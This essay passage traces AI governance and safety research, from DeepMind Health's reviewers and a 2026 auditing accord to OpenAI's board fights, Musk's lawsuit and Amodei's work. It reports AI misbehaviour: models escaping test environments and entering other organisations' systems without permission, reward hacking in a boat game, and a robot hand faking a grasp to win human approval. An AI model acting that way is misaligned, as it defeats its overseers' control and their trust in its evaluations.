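At Microsoft, Suleyman has relied on a different assurance, the company's reputation. He told Bloomberg in December 2025, in an interview that Movistar Plus+ (2025) also carried, that Microsoft was "very careful" and "highly trusted". As evidence, he said that 90 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, used it for email and other everyday software. He was speaking for his employer and may still want outside oversight. But a good record with email is weak evidence of how a company would behave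 with superintelligence, and he had spent years arguing that a company's good character was not enough.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

One form of outside oversight did operate for about two years, at DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led and which worked with British hospitals. Its main product, an app called Streams, warned doctors when a patient might have a serious kidney problem. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test the app, and most of those patients didn't know their records had been shared.

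In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, which included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The reviewers could question staff, examine documents and use a budget from DeepMind to hire their own experts. They published a report each year, but they could not block a contract or stop a product.

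For their first report, in July 2017, the reviewers commissioned a security test, which revealed only minor weaknesses. They also criticised DeepMind for doing too little at the start to involve patients and the public. Two days before the report, Britain's data protection regulator had ruled that the Royal Free broke the law when it handed over the records. The reviewers could embarrass DeepMind, but they lacked the regulator's power to make a legal finding and require the hospital to change its practices.

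In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked how DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to break its promises. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The reviewers' panel ended because, DeepMind said, a structure for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one.

This small trial, with an app much simpler than AGI, went well in some respects. The reviewers published useful findings and identified the biggest threat to their own work before it arrived, but they could do nothing about it. DeepMind had created the panel voluntarily, so the company's owner could reorganise the business and leave the panel with nothing to review.

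### What a board can do

A board with real authority could have refused to release a model, cancelled a military contract or dismissed a chief executive who misled it. These powers would have reduced the danger of one owner using AGI to dominate everyone else. They would also have helped against some kinds of misuse, because the board could have decided who got access.

They would do much less about a machine with the wrong aims. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal, and the best available test catches such goals 30 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to 7.2 per cent (0.07 divided by 0.97). If the test instead caught 95 per cent of dangerous models, still with no false alarms, a pass would reduce the chance to about 0.6 per cent. A board with the same authority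 would therefore learn much more from the better test about whether to use it.

An outside board could help with the control problem by refusing to release anything until researchers had a better test, whereas a company impatient to sell might not wait. But someone would still have to invent the test, and the board would depend largely on the laboratory's own staff to explain the results. Keeping the model unreleased also would not prevent harm during training.

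A board at one company also can't slow down other companies. If it delayed a model, its members would have to decide whether the delay had made the world safer, and the company's executives would argue that it had not.

Choosing the members of an outside board is also difficult, as Google found in March 2019 when it announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. Suleyman's principle leaves open whom AI companies should answer to, and people who all want outside oversight can disagree bitterly about who should provide it.

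### The auditors of 2026

Google agreed to let outsiders check its work when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the chip designer Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, also signed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team that checks those controls. An external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure problems get fixed.

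After a meeting in December, the White House published deadlines for the companies to hire their auditors (31 December) and to put minimum standards for their controls in place (31 January 2027). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the White House set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors may also start work before there are agreed standards to check the controls against.

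An auditor has much less power than the board DeepMind's founders wanted, which is probably one reason Google accepted an auditor. Project Mario would have given outsiders votes, whereas under the accord they write reports for a committee of the company's own directors. Those directors may be independent of management, but shareholders can replace them, and Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta. The DeepMind Health reviewers could at least tell the public what they had found, but none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditors' reports.

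The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) summarized its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could withdraw, as Alphabet did from Project Mario, though breaking a public promise to the president would be more embarrassing than ending private talks.

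The accord improves on Project Mario in one respect. Six competitors accepted the same terms together, so each has less reason to fear that checking its models will let the others get ahead. The accord doesn't reduce the risk of falling behind companies that haven't signed, including the Chinese laboratories.

Auditors could find some important faults. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have disclosed that models got out of their test environments, and Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude entered other organisations' systems without permission. An outside security expert could find a gap in a network before a model did. Identifying a model's goals is much harder, particularly if it hides its reasoning, and hiring an auditor doesn't supply a method for doing so.

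People also disagree about whom to trust with the job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The critics are right to ask about such ties, but people who have spent years worrying about dangerous AI are also more likely to know how to look for it. Commercial firms that sell AI assessments have a different conflict of interest, because they want the companies to hire them again. Avani Desai, who runs one of these firms, argued in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord had a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm could gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but the question is fair. Financial auditors work to detailed standards and can lose their licences,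 while people who audit AI do not yet face anything comparable.

Hassabis now favours a stronger check than a private board or an auditor. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (July 2026) reports that he asked the United States to create a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. If the body's powers had the force of law, Alphabet could not refuse to deal with it, and its decisions would also apply to DeepMind's American competitors. It would still need tests good enough for it to judge when to act.

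## OpenAI from 2017: no single person in command of AGI

DeepMind already had an owner when its founders began negotiating for an independent board, but OpenAI's founders could still choose one in 2017. They spent that summer arguing about whether it should be Elon Musk. In 2015 they had wanted to keep AI out of the hands of a few people. By 2017 they needed more computers than a charity could easily buy, and whoever paid would expect a say in how OpenAI used them.

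### Why openness turned into ownership

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters had become more important to AI research. They used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once, which he thought was of little use. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, which could then be 100 times bigger than was possible on a single machine. He attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and thought a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

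OpenAI had 600 graphics processors. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and about half that to run for a year. OpenAI could afford that, but he expected the bill to grow exponentially every year. He thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

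Unlike a published algorithm, which is available to everyone, a data centre has an owner who decides what runs there. A company could also pay for one more easily than a charity could. Brockman found in early 2018 that people were willing to donate to OpenAI but much keener to invest in it, and investors usually want shares and votes.

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that OpenAI should remain a non-profit. When Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI, Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a "government project", writing two question marks in place of a date for the latter. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

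### Musk's sixteen seats

On 28 August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk a summary of Brockman and Sutskever's position, which is included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he put in the hours, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

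They kept talking anyway, and on 13 September Musk set out a plan for the board. Ordinary shareholders would elect three directors, who in practice would be Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Investors in the first round, which Musk would dominate, would appoint four. Musk said he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would then grow to twelve people, or more likely sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Adding or removing a director would need the consent of all but one of the existing directors.

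| Directors on the board | Share held by Musk's four | Share held by Musk's four and the founders' three | Directors who must agree to add another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 100% | 6 |
| 12 | 33% | 58% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 44% | 15 |

Musk called a quarter of the influence his "min comfort level". He added that if everyone they had invited onto the board was against them, they should probably lose. He was not proposing permanent rule, but on a board of seven, any two directors could block a new member, so Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority for as long as he liked by rejecting every candidate. His control would have changed quickly only if he let it, but Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a guarantee.

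Musk also wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the shares. OpenAI says he told the others that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. The shares might have mattered for control too. Zilis and Brockman discussed whether a traditional board would one day replace the fixed seats. If shareholders then elected all the directors, a majority owner could have taken back any control he had given up. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

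### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, and on 19 September they were considering their final commitment. The next day, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email from both of them with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world because it had seemed hubristic to think seriously about succeeding.

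Musk was afraid that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever shared the fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to give Musk the means to create one himself. They didn't accuse him of planning to, but they cited his behaviour in the negotiation as evidence for their concern. He had said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would be "much more important than any individual".

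They also had doubts about Altman. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and they had not been able to trust his judgement fully. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how AGI connected to his political goals. But they credited him with standing his ground on long-term control while the prospect of valuable shares had distracted them from it.

The email objects strongly to one structure but doesn't describe an alternative. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had worked because Altman was a counterbalance to Musk, and that they were much worse in that role themselves. If they were right, Altman would need a counterbalance too if Musk left.

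Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool paying for their start-up. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

### Brockman's email of January 2018

A dictator can use AGI only if it obeys, so people who argue about who should be in charge of it are more or less assuming that the control problem will be solved. Brockman raised that problem again four months later. Musk wrote on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and Brockman replied that night with a plan to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with custom chips and a massive data centre.

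He also wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he thought OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into "the safety/control problem", which other institutions used as a fig leaf. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to convey a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan meaning that life under communism was preferable to death in nuclear war. By analogy, it would be better for Google to win than for OpenAI to destroy the world in a close race.

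This is Yudkowsky's argument that a good owner is not enough, but it appears in a letter about how to catch up with Google. Brockman may have seen little tension between the argument and that aim because he believed that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. OpenAI did not solve it in that time, and more than eight years after the letter it was pausing its training runs because a model had got onto the internet.

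Musk resigned as co-chair in February. That December he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but does not specify who decides when a system has met that standard.

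In the clause on shared benefits, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". This promise is weaker than what Brockman and Sutskever had demanded from Musk, since "unduly" permits some concentration and the clause doesn't stop one person from holding the power. OpenAI also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary has a legal duty to act for someone else, who can ordinarily sue if the fiduciary doesn't, but humanity can't sue. A state attorney general can take a charity to court for abandoning its purpose, but would have a hard time proving that a concentration of power was undue.

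In the Charter's clause on long-term safety, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other laboratories to adopt it. No other part of the Charter deals directly with the control problem. OpenAI set no budget or deadline for this research, so almost any amount would count as compliance.

The same clause addresses the race between developers with the most unusual promise in the document. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would be an excellent policy. A team that is content to see a careful rival win has an enmity of zero, so the rival can take every precaution without fear of losing to it.

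But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and would have to estimate the rival's chances without seeing its best models. The trigger also fails in a close race, when the pressure to cut precautions would be worst. Suppose three careful rivals each have an independent 30 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, but none of them passes 50 per cent, so OpenAI may go on competing with all three.

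In the clause on technical leadership, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Staying at the frontier may give a careful laboratory more influence over how others behave, but it doesn't reduce any of the dangers by itself, and it adds a competitor to the race. Nobody needed to enforce this clause, because investors, customers and ambitious researchers all wanted OpenAI to stay at the frontier too.

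Finally, OpenAI promised to cooperate with other institutions and kept the statement from Altman's draft that it expected to publish less. Publishing less reduces the risk of misuse and of a close race, but it leaves more power with the laboratory. OpenAI stated this only as an expectation, so publishing more or less would hardly break a commitment.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise to assist a rival as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Altman left this promise out of the principles he published in April 2026. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could include a pause, which the Charter never mentioned, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with a rival. In the same text, Altman promised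 to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but he didn't explain this omission.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the non-profit's board. Investors' returns had a limit, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors, and the non-profit would get the rest. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had seen no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". He added that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

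OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its cap on investors' returns was partly a safety measure. Without a cap, shareholders might want the company to chase unlimited profit and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. This reasoning works when the potential profits are very large. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly return 80 times an investor's money, while a reckless plan is equally likely to return 1,000 times the money or cause a disaster that leaves nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 500 times the money on average, so a selfish investor would choose it. With a cap of 100 times, its average return falls to 50 times, so the investor would choose the cautious plan. If the cautious plan returned 10 times the money and the reckless one were equally likely to return 60 times or nothing, the cap would make no difference because neither plan could reach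 it.

OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance. His only comment was that it should say explicitly that he had no financial interest in the new company.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board could dismiss the person in charge, a power that DeepMind's founders never got from Google. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman had no shares with which to outvote them, and Microsoft had no board seat despite having invested billions.

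More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Brockman and Sutskever had therefore been wrong in 2017 to dismiss the ability to leave, which turned out to be more powerful than the board. However, the staff used it to restore the chief executive the board had dismissed, and many had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The board had less authority than its bylaws suggested, because it could dismiss him but couldn't keep the staff or the computers without him.

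The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave the public and the staff hardly any reasons, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. A board that had prepared its case and had a successor ready might have succeeded. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He also said that directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after the dismissal, in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed the merger, and it didn't happen. The plan resembled the Charter's promise to help a careful rival that was close to AGI, but the directors were looking for someone to run the company and weren't responding to evidence of Anthropic's progress.

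### The restructuring

OpenAI next tried to weaken the non-profit's control over the company. It gave up that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and in October it completed a different restructuring that made the business a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns less than a quarter of the business but appoints its directors and can remove them. The attorneys general obtained a commitment that the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release.

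In principle, this is easier to enforce than the Charter was, because public officials negotiated it and can go to court. But Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that the Foundation's board and the company's board differed by only one person when the trial ended. The Foundation could therefore overrule the company only if its directors voted against a decision that nearly all of them had made as company directors.

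*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the restructuring to the disappearance of the word "safely" from the mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording year by year and shows that OpenAI cut the statement for 2024 to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter had already defined the mission in almost the same words in 2018, but it also made promises about safety, which the shortened statement leaves out.

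### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024. He argued that the roughly $40 million he had given OpenAI created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money only for an agreed charitable purpose. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported.

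In January 2026 she allowed claims of breach of trust, fraud and unjust enrichment to go to trial, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

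More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days. Brockman said the mission was his first priority, but he had written in his journal about how to make a billion dollars, and Local News Matters put his eventual gain at about $30 billion. Musk testified that AGI was too dangerous to build for profit. Yet in 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97 billion for the non-profit's assets, and he now builds AI at SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls. The court also heard that he called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting after the researcher warned him that a race to AGI could be unsafe. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control.

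This testimony damages both sides' claims to have cared only about the mission. It is weaker evidence that either man was wrong about the danger, since people can be greedy and still be right that AGI might kill everyone. Stuart Russell testified for Musk as an AI safety expert, but the judge did not let him use the word "extinction", which she thought would prejudice the jury. Her ruling is understandable in a case about a charity's money, but it kept Brockman's strongest reason for caution largely out of the trial.

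The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. The American Bazaar gives the resulting cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, with 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he learned that OpenAI no longer operated as a non-profit only in late 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. If the time limits had started then, all three claims would have been in time. The jurors unanimously rejected that argument. They could have done so without thinking he was lying, because a person can lose the right to sue by ignoring earlier warnings, and OpenAI had told him about the capped-profit company in 2019.

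The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding at once. Michigan Public (2026) quoted her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. The verdict neither approved nor condemned OpenAI's structure, because the judge and jury left open whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, and whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival.

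Time limits on lawsuits protect people from having to defend old decisions after memories have faded, but they work badly for promises about AGI. A donor who saw OpenAI create a capped-profit company in 2019 could reasonably have waited to see whether it would serve the mission. By the time OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, it would have been too late to sue over the company's creation.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He faces poor odds. The law professor Shubha Ghosh said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that appeals on such grounds are very rare because the rule is usually clear. Even if Musk won, the appeals court would have to send the case back before anyone could rule on the founding promises.

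Musk also has antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. In July the judge issued an order that could let them go ahead, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). Separately, two of his companies have accused OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the chatbot market. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) reported that Apple settled in September and that a Texas jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027. These cases concern competition between companies, so a court could decide them without ruling on who should have authority over AGI.

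## Amodei and colleagues: test and train the strongest models

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, treated safety mainly as a matter of how a trained system behaves. Researchers can measure behaviour, change the training and measure again. Whereas Yudkowsky wanted a safe design before anyone built a powerful machine, Amodei and his colleagues wanted to experiment on the most capable machines they could get, because they expected to learn less from weaker ones.

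### The cleaning robot

In June 2016 Amodei, then at Google Brain, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Olah and four others from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper listed safety problems that researchers could start on at once. They called these problems accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They avoided superintelligence because they thought discussions of it tended to be speculative and imprecise, and because the same problems already existed in ordinary machine learning. Someone who shared LeCun's doubts about superintelligence could therefore work on the list too.

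They illustrated the five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the mistake lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | The objective covers the mess and ignores everything else |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess | The objective has an easy solution that nobody intended |
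| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers | People know the right answer, but the robot can't ask them about every object |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop | Some errors do lasting damage, even if the robot learns from them |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor | The new place differs from the one where it trained |

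Side effects show how hard even the simplest of these is. Designers could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but it would then try to stop other people from changing things too. They could compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe, as when a robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Or they could penalise it for having too much influence. One standard measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes hardly counts, because it has only two settings. The robot might also smash the vase now to lower its measured influence, since it would no longer have the option of smashing it later.

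Amodei and colleagues found these flaws by thinking, much as Yudkowsky had found the flaw in rewarding a machine for human smiles. But this time, other researchers could test the next idea on a small simulated robot.

None of the five problems concerns a system that behaves well because it recognises a test. Distributional shift comes closest, but there the robot fails because it doesn't notice that the factory is different from the office. A system that does notice such differences can behave well only when it is being tested, a problem that became important ten years later.

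### The boat that never finished

Amodei moved to OpenAI in 2016. That December, he and Jack Clark described a real case of reward hacking in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

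This happened without any programming error. The score was a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what people want, and the agent found a way to score highly without doing what they wanted. DeepMind (2020) later used the boat to illustrate a general problem. Designers often give an agent small rewards along the way because learning from the final result alone would take too long. These rewards can change which behaviour earns the most, unless they are "potential-based". In a race, that could mean giving points for each metre of progress and taking them away for each metre back, so that a full circle earns nothing.

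That fix works for a race because distance along a course is easy to measure. It is much less useful for getting a machine to tidy an office or answer honestly, because tidiness and honesty are harder to measure. Amodei and Clark thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, Amodei helped show how a machine could learn from such feedback.

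### Learning from people's choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them the score. The researchers included Amodei and DeepMind's Legg. OpenAI and DeepMind could evidently cooperate on safety research even though Musk and Hassabis distrusted each other.

The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

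1. An agent acts, at first at random, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices, and its predictions supply the reward for the agent.

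The reward model gives a score to each moment in a clip. If the scores in two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)),

where exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x*. Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which for each comparison is −ln of the probability it gave to the clip the person chose. When the first clip leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person picks that clip and 2.13 if the person picks the other. The loss is therefore largest when the model gave a high probability to the clip the person rejected. People sometimes make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which limits the probability for either clip to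 95 per cent.

In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In that time the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backflips directly, but the robot they trained on it flipped less elegantly. Like a backflip, much of what people want from AI is easy to recognise but hard to define.

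Christiano and colleagues also tried tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked almost as well as the real score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. In one game, Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of it are confusing. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reported that Amodei said the results were limited to very simple environments.

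People also had to keep giving feedback as the agent changed. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies went on for ever. This happened because the reward model had captured only part of the goal.

In the most worrying failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put itself between it and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

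People approved of clips that looked like grasping, so training produced more of them, though the hand had no plan to deceive anyone. Each comparison records what a person believes about a clip, so an agent can earn approval by changing that belief instead of the facts. The researchers caught this because the trick was simple and they knew what grasping looks like. They would have a much harder time catching a trick in a long piece of software or a proof that they could barely follow.

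### GPT-2: a trial of withholding a model

Amodei's team had to deal with a separate problem, misuse, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would not release the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI cited the sentence in its Charter about publishing less as AI advanced.

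GPT-2 was not very good by later standards. It usually took a few tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it might not be the right choice. It knew that other researchers could build such a model, so it hoped to give people time to discuss what to do.

At first, OpenAI released only a small version, with 117 million parameters. In May it released a version with 345 million and gave the two larger versions to selected partners who worked on AI and security. Under this approach, which it called staged release, people could study how others used a weaker model before a stronger one came out. A version about half the size of the full model followed in August, and the full model in November.

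Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, accused it of spreading fear while making its results impossible for others to reproduce. In August two graduate students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. They argued that withholding the model did little good because anyone willing to spend that much could make a copy.

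Some other groups followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists Hugging Face, which withheld a large conversational model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, and withheld its larger versions.

The partners' studies gave some support to the original fears. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the full model's writing slightly more credible than that of the version half its size. Others at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and considered that rate too low for the detector to be used alone. But by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

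That result could mean that the model was never very dangerous or that the delay gave people time to prepare. OpenAI had no comparison case to show which, and the students' copy had already been public for more than two months. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledges that others had released larger models since August, but the company finished the plan to give future developers a complete example.

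 MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI found both the stages and the research partnerships worth repeating.

The trial was a useful test of staged release, which lets people learn from a weak model before they face a strong one. This suits Amodei's way of working. But staged release works only while the developer is ahead of everyone else, and the developer can't undo a stage once the weights are public.

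### Why Amodei left

OpenAI built GPT-2 by making an earlier model more than ten times larger. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders measured how reliably language models improve with scale and found scaling laws, formulas that predict the improvement from more computing power, data and parameters. They then led the work on GPT-3, which was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group at OpenAI had believed strongly that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that size alone would not give a model good values, so safety needed separate work. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that he had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

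This is a founder's account of leaving a company that became his main competitor, so he probably left out some of the quarrel. But it fits what the group did next. They wanted to decide for themselves how carefully to build very large models. They didn't object to building them, since they went on to build more.

### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for studying the strongest models. Anthropic thought it more likely than not that AI would soon match people at most intellectual work, and said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It compared the difficulty to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It expected researchers who relied on theory alone to miss important problems and waste effort on others that would never arise.

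Anthropic gave several reasons why experiments on small models would not be enough. The most serious problems, such as deliberate deception, might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only with a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Researchers must also see how a method's results change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need to work with them to prove it.

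The argument is strongest for problems that depend on a model's ability. Nobody could have studied whether the CoastRunners agent recognised a test, because it had no concept of one. The argument is weaker as a reason to lead the field. A laboratory a year behind the frontier could still study models far more capable than GPT-3, and many outside researchers do useful work on models that others have released.

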